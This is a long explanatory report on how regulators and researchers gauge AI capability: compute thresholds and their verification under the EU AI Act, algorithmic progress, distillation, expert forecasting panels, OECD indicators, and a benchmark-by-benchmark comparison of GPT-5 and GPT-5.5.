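The Commission lets developers use any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could then be anything from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵, and the upper end is just over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues would require developers to use both methods and average the two results, partly so that regulators could compare them.

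### Who could check the figure

The developer holds most of the information either formula needs, so regulators largely have to rely on what it reports. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had set up an independent technical way to check reported figures or discover undisclosed training runs.

The EU AI Office can request documents from developers and compare the two estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer broke the rules. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a developer could report half the true figure without raising suspicion. A developer that invented a consistent set of inputs would also pass the check.

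Cloud companies have better evidence because they bill for chip time, so they know how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected. Ansari rates these records as usable now. The records give only an upper limit on training compute, because the customer may have used some of the time for other work. Software can help distinguish training from other work by power use and network traffic. It was 95% accurate in tests across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise what they are doing.

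Cloud records also have gaps that better software wouldn't close. A developer can split its training between several cloud companies or use its own data centres. Google trains its models on its own chips, so its cloud division's records would not be independent evidence. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission would need another government's cooperation or the company's consent.

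An electricity meter can show that a large group of chips is busy, but not whether it is training a language model or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published estimate of how often this method would raise a false alarm. Counters built into the chips would be more direct, but leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and it would take about four more years before enough chips had them.

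Regulators could also investigate any model that scores much better on tests than its reported compute would suggest. This works only while compute is a good predictor of capability. A surprisingly good score might come from underreported compute, but also from a better training method or from test questions in the training data. A regulator might learn more from an employee who knows the true figure, and EU whistleblower protections cover reports of breaches of the AI Act.

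### Why compute tracked capability

During pre-training, a model tries to predict the next token, and its "loss" measures how bad the predictions are. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, showed that the loss falls smoothly as compute increases. In their fit, the loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, so ten times the compute reduced the loss by about 11%. Researchers call regularities like this scaling laws.

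Models with a lower loss also tended to do better on benchmarks. The relationship holds reasonably well for average scores over many tasks, but Erben and colleagues warn that compute does not reliably predict performance on an individual task. Governments are often most worried about individual tasks, such as planning a cyberattack or helping someone make a virus.

Training compute worked as a proxy for capability partly because developers used nearly all of it in the same way, for pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that the share was 90–99% when the EU was drafting the AI Act. Epoch wrote that analysis with people from Google DeepMind, whose parent company has to comply with the Act. Total compute was also growing so fast that small differences in how well developers used it mattered less.

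Even then, developers divided their compute differently between larger models and more data. One model in the Commission's annex has 600 million parameters but took 1.7 times as much compute to train as another with 3.8 billion, because its developer trained it on 11 times as much text. A developer may prefer a smaller model because it is cheaper to run, even if the same compute could have produced a more capable one.

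### Better algorithms

Developers keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by choosing better data, changing the model's design and improving the training procedure. Researchers call the combined effect algorithmic progress and express it as the factor by which the compute needed falls each year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024, from results for 231 language models, that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to factors between 5.3 and 1.8. Other estimates are about 6 times a year, or 16 to 60 times. The differences compound quickly. If a certain capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, then in three years it would take:

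| Algorithmic progress per year | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 10²⁵ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 6 times | 10²⁵ / 6³ ≈ 4.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| 16 times | 10²⁵ / 16³ ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 60 times | 10²⁵ / 60³ ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

The last row is hard to believe. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could do 4.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in about 32 hours, and nobody is known to have trained anything like a model of the 10²⁵ class with so little compute. A rate of 60 times a year might hold for a short period or for one kind of task. It could also result from leaving out some of the compute. If a small new model matches a large old one because it learned from a larger model's answers, counting only the small model's own training will make the efficiency gain look enormous.

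Effective compute is an attempt to correct for this. It is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data since a reference date. If algorithmic progress is a constant factor g per year, then after t years

effective compute = C × gᵗ

With g = 3, a model trained on 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP three years after the reference date has an effective compute of 10²⁵. With g = 6 its effective compute would be 8 × 10²⁵, and with g = 60 about 8 × 10²⁸. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than plain compute, but much harder to measure.

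To get better evidence on g, a developer would have to train models with the old and new methods and compare how much compute each needs for the same result. Erben and colleagues think such experiments cost too much at the scale of the largest models. They add that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, which a constant yearly factor can't represent. An inspector can check plain compute against bills and chip logs, but has no record of how much compute a developer would have needed with the methods of three years ago.

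### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of BERT's training compute. Leading developers now routinely distill models. According to Epoch AI, Meta used its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, as the teacher for the smaller ones.

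Suppose a teacher model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and its student took 5 × 10²⁴. Under the Commission's rules, the developer doesn't have to count the teacher's training towards the student's total, so the student falls below the 10²⁵ threshold even if it is almost as capable as the teacher. Without this exemption, a developer that used one teacher for twenty students would report the teacher's compute twenty times. The exemption does less harm if the teacher is above the threshold and the regulator knows about it. But if the developer keeps the teacher for internal use, or if another company trains a student on the teacher's outputs, the regulator may know only about the student.

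Synthetic data can have a similar effect. Microsoft's phi-4 was trained on a large amount of text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model. Epoch estimates that generating this text took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, and calls this an extreme case. A developer that includes this compute in its total still leaves out the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4o.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

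In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model problems, scores its attempts and adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Since 2024, developers have used this method to train models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by training GPT-4o further with this method. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. The extra training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Epoch thinks the same amount of additional pre-training would have made almost no difference.

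Some of that gain comes from o1 doing more computation when it answers, and OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o. DeepSeek published more about its R1-Zero model. Early in reinforcement learning, the model scored 10% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and after 8,000 steps it scored 71%. This training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. An operation at this stage can therefore raise capability much more than one at another stage, but regulators count them all equally.

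Developers then increased this kind of training quickly, and in 2025 Epoch reported that the compute used for it had been growing about tenfold every three to five months. If it started at a tenth of pre-training and kept up that pace, it would overtake pre-training within four to seven months. It can't grow that fast for long, because once it takes up most of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. The gains from each operation may also shrink by then, in which case total compute could become a better guide to capability again.

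OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 in August. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train. OpenAI seems to have got better results by putting more reinforcement learning into a smaller model than by pre-training a larger one. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for either model, so Epoch could be wrong. If Epoch is right, a regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have ranked the less capable one higher.

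Epoch expected the reversal to be temporary, with GPT-6 using more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there seem to be no public estimates of the compute used to train it or the other leading closed models of 2026. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the largest training runs still produce the most capable models.

### Computation at the time of use

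A model's capability also depends on how much computation it does when someone uses it. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores with the Standard harness varied widely with reasoning effort, although its training compute was the same. Tools can also change what a model can do without changing its training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's software that lets a model work directly with a programmer's files and other programs.

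Erben and colleagues would leave this computation out of any threshold for developers, because it happens after training and often under someone else's control. That is reasonable for a legal duty, since a developer can't report what its customers will do next year. But it means that two models with the same training compute can differ widely in what an attacker with a large budget could get from them. A developer can also use a model's long reasoning to produce training data for its next model, in which case this computation would count towards the next model's total.

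### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but they still think it is the best way to decide which models need further scrutiny. Developers can calculate it easily, and others can in principle check it. It also rises with the cost of training, so the requirements mostly don't apply to small companies and universities. In their scheme, a model that exceeds the compute threshold has to undergo tests and a risk assessment, and the results determine which safeguards it needs. If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer has done some unnecessary testing but hasn't had to withdraw it.

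They also argue that compute is hard to game, because a developer who cuts it ends up with a weaker model. This argument was more convincing in 2024. A developer can now shift much of the compute to training a teacher model, which the Commission doesn't count towards the student model, or use more compute when the model runs.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to Erben and colleagues, she argued that smaller models often outperform larger ones, that nobody had given a clear scientific reason for the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, and that fixed thresholds soon go out of date. She also objected that the rules didn't explain how to count compute, and that compute doesn't reflect the effects of better data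 and training methods.

Heim and Koessler replied that her paper lacked nuance about what compute thresholds are for and misdescribed the existing rules. The Commission has since explained how to count training compute, which partly answers one of her complaints. The growth of distillation and reinforcement learning has strengthened her point about smaller models. In response to that point, Erben and colleagues note that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it. But the Commission first has to find out what the model can do, and the threshold is meant to spare it from testing every model.

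Much of the disagreement is about whether dangerous capabilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Epoch AI thinks this will probably remain true of frontier capabilities in general, though it warns that compute could become a poor guide even to which models are at the frontier. If a capability appears first in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold of 10²⁵ covers that model. Algorithmic progress then brings the capability within reach of models below the threshold. This takes about two years and one month if training efficiency improves 3 times a year, about 15 months at 6 times, and about 10 months at 16 times. Regulators have that long to test the first models and prepare for the smaller ones, which the threshold won't cover.

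## Asking experts to judge and forecast capability

Some abilities have no good test, and nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. So a government that wants to know whether models can negotiate, or how well next year's models will do at chemistry, has to ask experts. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining their judgements. Governments more often get expert advice from reports that experts write together without much of that structure.

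### From a question to an estimate

The organisers first have to choose a panel. AI companies' staff know most about forthcoming models, but their employers may gain or lose from the answer. Chemists know how hard the chemistry is but may not know what models can do, while people with a good forecasting record may know little about either subject. Mixing these groups helps because people from different groups are less likely to make the same mistakes.

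A forecasting question has to be one that somebody can later answer. "Will AI soon be good at dangerous chemistry?" is too vague. A better question is whether any model released by the end of 2027 will score at least 80% on DualChem, the American centre's chemistry benchmark, where the best score so far is about 67%. The organisers also need to state which test software counts, how many attempts a model gets and whether a refusal is a wrong answer.

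In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, each expert answers privately. This keeps a famous or talkative member from swaying the others before they have formed their own estimates. A coordinator then sends everyone the anonymous estimates and reasons, and asks for new answers. The exercise may run for several rounds. A one-off questionnaire, such as the survey of thresholds by Schuett and colleagues, stops after the first round.

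Suppose three experts put the chance that a model will score 80% on a test at 10%, 30% and 70%. Their reasons may show that they interpreted the question differently, with the first counting refusals as failures and the third not. The organisers can then reword it. Or the third expert may know of a new training method, which would be a good reason for the others to raise their estimates. But people also change their answers because they dislike being the odd one out, and the numbers alone don't show why someone changed their answer. Organisers should therefore keep the first answers and publish the final spread along with the combined estimate.

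### Combining 10%, 30% and 70%

If the three experts keep to their answers, the median is 30%, the middle value. The mean is (10 + 30 + 70)/3, or 36.7%. A third method converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and takes their geometric mean:

(1/9 × 3/7 × 7/3)^(1/3) = (1/9)^(1/3) ≈ 0.481

Converting back gives 0.481/1.481, or 32.5%.

The three results are close, so the choice of method hardly matters here. It matters more when an expert is almost certain. If the first expert had answered 1%, the median would still be 30% and the mean would be 33.7%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 17.8%. Giving that answer so much influence is sensible only if the expert has strong evidence and isn't just overconfident. With the geometric mean of odds, an answer of 0% would bring the combined estimate to zero whatever the others thought. The organisers should choose a method before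 they see the answers so that they can't pick the result they prefer.

### Checking the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
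|---|---|---|
| First expert, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Second expert and median, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Third expert, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Geometric mean of odds, 32.5% | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Mean, 36.7% | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The three experts' average score is 0.46 if the event happens and 0.20 if it doesn't. The mean forecast does better by about 0.06 in both cases, because it always beats the experts' average score by the variance of their forecasts. One of the experts still beats the mean in either case, but nobody knows in advance which one.

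A single outcome can't show that a 30% forecast was wrong. If a panel gives each of a hundred events a 30% chance, about thirty of them should happen. For numerical forecasts, such as benchmark scores, results should be above the panel's median forecast about half the time.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and surveys experts on AI, published a forecast that proved too low. Its panel expected a score of 14% for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming-contest problems. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, scored 33% on one of the problem sets, so a model that could score more than twice the forecast already existed when 2026 began. This result is weaker evidence than a score on several sets would be, since another set might be harder.

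Experts have been too cautious about mathematics as well. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many experts had predicted. Two misses in the same direction suggest a bias, but people remember surprises better than forecasts that came true, so estimating the bias would require the experts' answers to every question, including those with unsurprising outcomes.

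Forecasts of time horizons are harder to check, because the tests may not include long enough tasks. The United Nations panel cited a doubling time of four to seven months for certain software tasks. If that continued, it wrote, AI agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. At the panel's rate, the horizon would reach a 40-hour working week after 1.7 more doublings, or 7 to 12 months, between September 2026 and February 2027. METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the forecast could come true without anyone being able to confirm it, unless METR's newer, longer tasks prove good enough.

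### The OECD's five levels

The OECD has used expert judgement to rate AI on a fixed scale. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists helped build its AI Capability Indicators, which cover nine domains with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as finding documents with Google Search. A system at level 5 would reproduce every aspect of the corresponding human ability. Another 25 researchers reviewed the work in late 2024, some looking at the whole framework and others at a single scale. The OECD published the indicators in June 2025 as a beta version that it still expected to revise.

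The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how experts used evidence to assign AI a level in each domain. They described the main steps in the domain, ordered them by difficulty for AI, and then used benchmark results, competitions and studies of individual systems to find the highest level at which AI performed reliably. Language and vision have decades of benchmarks, while social interaction and creativity lack formal tests. Standard benchmarks often cover the middle levels of a scale but not the upper ones, where the experts had to estimate.

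The ratings below are for the best systems of November 2024, and the main reasons for them come from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*. Metacognition means keeping track of one's own thinking and knowledge.

| Domain | Level | Systems at that level | Main reason or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o | Weak analytical reasoning, invented facts |
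| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o and similar models; social robots | Good social memory in models, but limited social perception |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based systems, for example for logistics | Better than people, but only in narrow fields |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing system | Efficient and surprising strategies |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced language models | Trouble with unfamiliar information and with judging their own knowledge |
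| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | No gradual learning from contact with the world |
| Vision | 3 | Leading vision systems | Trouble with large changes in lighting or objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | Need for highly controlled surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery and industrial robots | No reliable multi-step work or collaboration with people |

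Each rating describes the best AI system of any kind, which may not be a frontier model. The level 3 rating for creativity was based on AlphaZero, while language models were typically at level 2. In problem solving, language models reached only level 1 because they made things up and failed unpredictably, according to the OECD's blog post *From PISA to AI*. The OECD's experts also found that the same models met some of the requirements for level 3, so a single level can't describe a system that does some hard things and fails at easier ones.

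The rule for awarding a level isn't entirely clear either. In one chapter, the OECD requires a system to have "most aspects" of the ability described at a level. In another, it says a rated system can reproduce "all aspects" up to that level, but adds that any specific system may lack some. The difference matters for language, where the experts placed language models on the border between levels 2 and 3. They gave the models a 3 even though the models couldn't reason well analytically or learn as they went along. If "all aspects" had been strictly required, the models would have been rated 2.

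### What one level of progress means

The levels are ranked, but the gap between levels 2 and 3 is not necessarily the same size as the gap between 3 and 4. In 2024, the OECD still used AlphaZero, a system from 2017, as its example of the highest creativity rating. A rating can stay the same through several generations of models, so the indicators are a poor measure of progress from one generation to the next.

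The experts put the steps that AI had already taken at the bottom of each OECD scale and the remaining ones at the top. The OECD acknowledges that this is indirectly why all nine ratings came out at 2 or 3, so their average of 2.4 doesn't mean that AI is about halfway to human ability. *From PISA to AI* describes AI as well behind humans on all the scales, which partly follows from defining the top level as every aspect of a human ability.

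The same technical advance could count differently on different scales. Language models often present invented information as fact, a fault known as hallucination. On the knowledge scale, experts expect AI to overcome this fault at level 5. On the metacognition scale, the critical evaluation of knowledge appears at level 3. Fixing hallucination would therefore help systems take the next step on the metacognition scale but the last step on the knowledge scale. The OECD suggests that later versions may need to make the scales consistent.

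Human abilities change slowly, so the OECD can use the same scale for its indicators much longer than it could use a benchmark that saturates within a year or two. An official will also learn more from reading that vision systems struggle with changes in lighting than from a score of 0.893 on MMLU-Pro. This makes the indicators more useful for planning education or thinking about jobs than for deciding when a legal duty should begin.

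The ratings have to be up to date for that, however. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026 and left reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek's R1 for that edition. By June 2026, the page for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project featured a new measure of how exposed occupations are to AI, but no second edition of the ratings. The available ratings still described systems from November 2024, and the newest reasoning model the experts had considered was a preview of o1.

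*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares AI's level in each of the nine abilities with the level each occupation requires, and calculates a "capability gap". The gap was smallest for administrative and routine information work, and largest for jobs that need judgement, responsibility and an understanding of other people. This ranking seems plausible, but the size of the gaps is harder to interpret. If the levels aren't evenly spaced, a gap of one level may be small in language and very large in manipulation.

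The OECD also planned to start a monthly survey of experts in 2026, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists. It would cover abilities that public benchmarks don't test. Monthly answers could show that researchers had begun making progress on a problem well before a whole level changed.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments invited to Bletchley also support an international review of the evidence, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, the International AI Safety Report (2026), which appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. A separate advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and from international organisations including the EU, the OECD and the UN.

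That panel advises Bengio, as chair, on the report's development. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* summarises the principles behind the process, which include openness and a wide range of expertise. They also require the writers to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. Knowing the reasons helps officials because a new test might settle a disagreement between groups that trust different tests, but more testing won't help if the groups mean different things by "capability".

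Disagreement written this way is still hard to measure. The second edition's finding that capabilities "have continued to improve rapidly" could come from 100 experts who expect similar progress next year, or from a group as divided as the three in the example above. "Rapidly" also gives no probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. The report contributes more by combining different kinds of evidence. It says that models have reached gold-medal level in mathematics and completed software tasks that take people several hours, but still fail at some seemingly simple tasks.

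On biological weapons, the experts had to rely more on companies. The International AI Safety Report notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. This is good evidence that the companies were worried, but weaker evidence of how much the models would have helped.

A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explains why the team began publishing shorter "Key Updates" between editions. When the first edition came out, reasoning models were new and their importance was unclear. By the first update, millions of people used them every day.

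### The UN and EU panels

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates across 140 countries, according to Shein's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (2026). NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI* says they serve three-year terms and are independent of any government or company. Bengio also chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

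The panel concluded that capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. As evidence, it cited the best scores on three benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for general-purpose models, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond it rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%, and on FrontierMath from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The support of 40 experts doesn't make these figures more accurate, and Epoch AI was still correcting errors in FrontierMath in June, a few weeks before the panel's report came out.

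The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement. Its members present their report as a "broad consensus" and add that no member is expected to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that this obscures the disagreements the panel was supposed to document. They quote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which is stronger than what the panel wrote. Their main complaint still holds, because the disclaimer doesn't show which findings were contested or how many members had doubts. They want the panel to publish its rules for reaching a conclusion, set out competing views and state how confident it is in each.

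Tucker and colleagues also found no declarations of interests from the panel's members. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues say these omissions aren't evidence of improper influence. Dignum discloses an interest of her own, having sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

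The EU's scientific panel of 60 experts has a more specific job. Under the AI Act, its members advise the AI Office on which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, help develop evaluation methods and can alert the office to a possible risk. They must be independent of AI providers and publish declarations of interest. They can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, while the UN panel has no comparable legal power. Experts should also give more precise answers when asked about one model and one legal test than when asked about AI as a whole.

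### When experts make the same mistakes

Averaging works because some experts guess too high and others too low. It does much less good if they all rely on the same evidence. Suppose each of *n* experts has a typical error *s*, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*. The typical error of their average is

s × √( [1 + (n − 1)r] / n )

If the errors of 40 experts are uncorrelated, the error of their average estimate is about 16% of a single expert's. If the correlation is 0.5, it is 72%, and increasing the panel to 100 reduces that only to 71%. A government would reduce the error more by adding a few experts with different evidence than by adding 60 who have read the same papers.

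International panels probably share many of their errors. Bengio leads two of them, and both panels' reports cite the Mathematical Olympiad results and progress on software tasks. When the reports agree, they are therefore not fully independent evidence.

Much of the shared evidence also comes from the companies. The United Nations panel wrote that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety tests. Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel relied heavily on such evidence for its own findings. The criticism is partly fair. The panel took its benchmark figures from Epoch AI, which is independent of the developers, but OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the three benchmarks. Legal powers to demand information would help more than a larger panel.

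Delay is easier to reduce. In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* proposed that each of the panel's working groups report every six months and publish extra reports on urgent topics. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the panel planned shorter briefs on fast-moving issues. The panel's next annual report is for the second Global Dialogue, in May 2027. If time horizons double every four to seven months, they would grow by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 in the ten months between the two reports.

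Governments will need expert judgement because they have no test results that settle many of their questions. For example, the trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to show whether models helped novices produce a virus. Until somebody runs a larger trial, a government could ask virologists, laboratory teachers and experienced forecasters how likely it is that a current model would double novices' success rate. It could collect their answers privately before any discussion. Within weeks, it would have an estimate and a record of how much the experts disagreed. A later trial could show which experts were right.

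## The same step in capability measured by different methods

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, eight and a half months later. Several organisations have measured both models, or a close substitute for one of them, so the step between them is a fair test of whether the methods agree.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5

| Measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
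| Epoch index | 150.0 | 158.6 | +8.6 points |
| CAISI combined score | About 800 (substitute) | 1260 | About +460 points, or 14 times the odds |
| SWE-bench Verified, run by CAISI | 63% | 81% | +18 percentage points, or 2.5 times the odds |
| METR 50% time horizon | 214 minutes | Not measured | Unknown |
| METR speed-up test | No real gain | About 1% | No ratio possible |
| AISI 80% cyber horizon | Not stated | Near the limit of the tasks | Unknown |
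| AISI range "The Last Ones" | Not stated | 3 of 10 attempts | Unknown |
| Training compute | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (speculative) | Not published | Unknown |
| Randomised uplift trial | No separate result | No known trial | Unknown |
| OECD expert ratings | Not rated | Not rated | Unknown |

The index scores and the compute estimate come from a table by Epoch AI, which labels the estimate "speculative". The table lists GPT-5 at "high" reasoning effort and GPT-5.5 at "xhigh", so some of the gain may be due to GPT-5.5 doing more computation per answer.

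CAISI gave no combined score for GPT-5 in its May or July reports, so the 800 used here is the score of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI judged to perform similarly. V4 Pro's score of 149.7 on Epoch's index supports the substitution. But CAISI had published some of GPT-5's individual test results in December 2025, and V4 Pro later scored higher on all four tests that appear in both reports, by 11 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by about 4 or 5 on the others. GPT-5 may have done better on the remaining tests, or CAISI may have changed its settings. If neither is true, GPT-5's score should be somewhat below 800, and the gain is more than 460 points.

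METR's page of time horizons lists GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. GPT-5's time horizon depends on the task set, at 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's old tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the new ones. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, put it at about 3 hours, after METR had corrected a curve-fitting mistake.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a different test, on which METR compared GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 directly. Each model could spend up to $10,000 trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made the training 33 times faster, so the easy improvements were gone. GPT-5's apparent gains turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1%. METR estimated, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 for each 1% improvement.

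### Why the units don't convert

The difference between two models' scores on CAISI's scale gives their relative odds of solving a given task. Epoch's index places a model relative to two older ones across a mix of benchmarks. A time horizon measures how long a task a model can handle, mostly in software. Training compute measures how much calculation the developer used to train a model, regardless of how capable the model turned out to be.

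Even the two combined scores, which look the most alike, do not convert at a fixed rate. Between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6, CAISI's score rises by 199 points and Epoch's by 5.8, or 34 CAISI points for each Epoch point. Between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the scores rise by 261 and 3.1, or about 85 CAISI points for each Epoch point. Epoch's confidence intervals for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 overlap, so some of this difference may be noise. The tests also differ. CAISI gives a fifth of the weight to cybersecurity, where GPT-5.5 had one of its largest leads over Opus 4.6, while Epoch leaves many cyber benchmarks out of its general index.

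Epoch's index has a rough exchange rate with time horizons. Epoch AI noted that when it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, the 8.6 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 would multiply the horizon by

2^(8.6/5) ≈ 3.3

and GPT-5.5's horizon would be about 12 hours. We can check the rule on Opus 4.6, which is 5.6 points above GPT-5. The rule predicts a little under 8 hours for it, and METR measured about 12. According to Lee, METR's interval for that model runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the measurement doesn't refute the rule, but it doesn't do much to confirm it either.

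### Large gains on one scale and small ones on another

A model's progress can look uneven because it has improved more in some fields than in others. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model can score 160 in mathematics but 155 overall if it is better at mathematics than its other results would suggest. Highly specialised models can get a low overall score despite being very good in their own field. Epoch scales each domain version of the index to the same level as the general one, so these versions can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than software engineering.

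The scoring rule can produce the same effect even when the underlying ability improves smoothly. To complete the attack in AISI's range "The Last Ones", a model has to pass all 32 steps. If the steps are independent and equally difficult, a model with a 95% chance of passing each step has about a 19% chance of completing the attack (0.95³²), while a model with a 98% chance per step has about a 52% chance (0.98³²). Three percentage points per step nearly triple the expected number of completed attacks.

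Real results also show a much larger gap between models when the measure is completed attacks rather than average progress. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of an attack on average, about 60% as far as the strongest American models, which reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the attack in only 1 of 10 attempts, against 6 or 7 of 10 for the best models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% because it got partway through many exploits, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choice on the target. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

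Saturation can make an increase in capability look smaller than it is. GPT-5 scored 92% on the mathematics test OTIS-AIME, so GPT-5.5 could gain at most 8 percentage points there, even with its perfect score.

### Whether progress sped up in 2026

Progress in public models clearly sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April. That score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since then. Epoch also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October.

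On Epoch's index, the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 is a rate of 12 points a year, or 16 if we use GPT-5.5 Pro, the stronger version that OpenAI released on the same day. Rates measured over shorter periods are less stable. OpenAI's best score rose from 154.7 in December 2025 to 161.3 in April 2026, a rate of 18 points a year. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored no higher in June, and extending the period to its release lowers the rate to about 13. The index therefore gives no good evidence that public models as a whole were improving faster in the first half of 2026.

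If GPT-5 is at 800, CAISI's scores suggest that the monthly gain was about three times as large after Opus 4.6 as before it. On Epoch's index, the monthly gain for the same three models rose by only about a third. Both comparisons depend heavily on Opus 4.6's score, so neither establishes a new trend.

The case is stronger for cyberattacks. If the cyber horizon had doubled every 4.7 months, AISI's faster estimate, it would have grown about 3.5-fold between the two releases. GPT-5.5 came out well above that trend, solving five of the six longest tasks every time even with AISI's limit on tokens. Epoch's cyber index, which combines about 15 benchmarks, provides some support. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13. Both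 sets of results support an unusually large jump in hacking ability in spring 2026, but they can't show whether later models kept up the faster pace.

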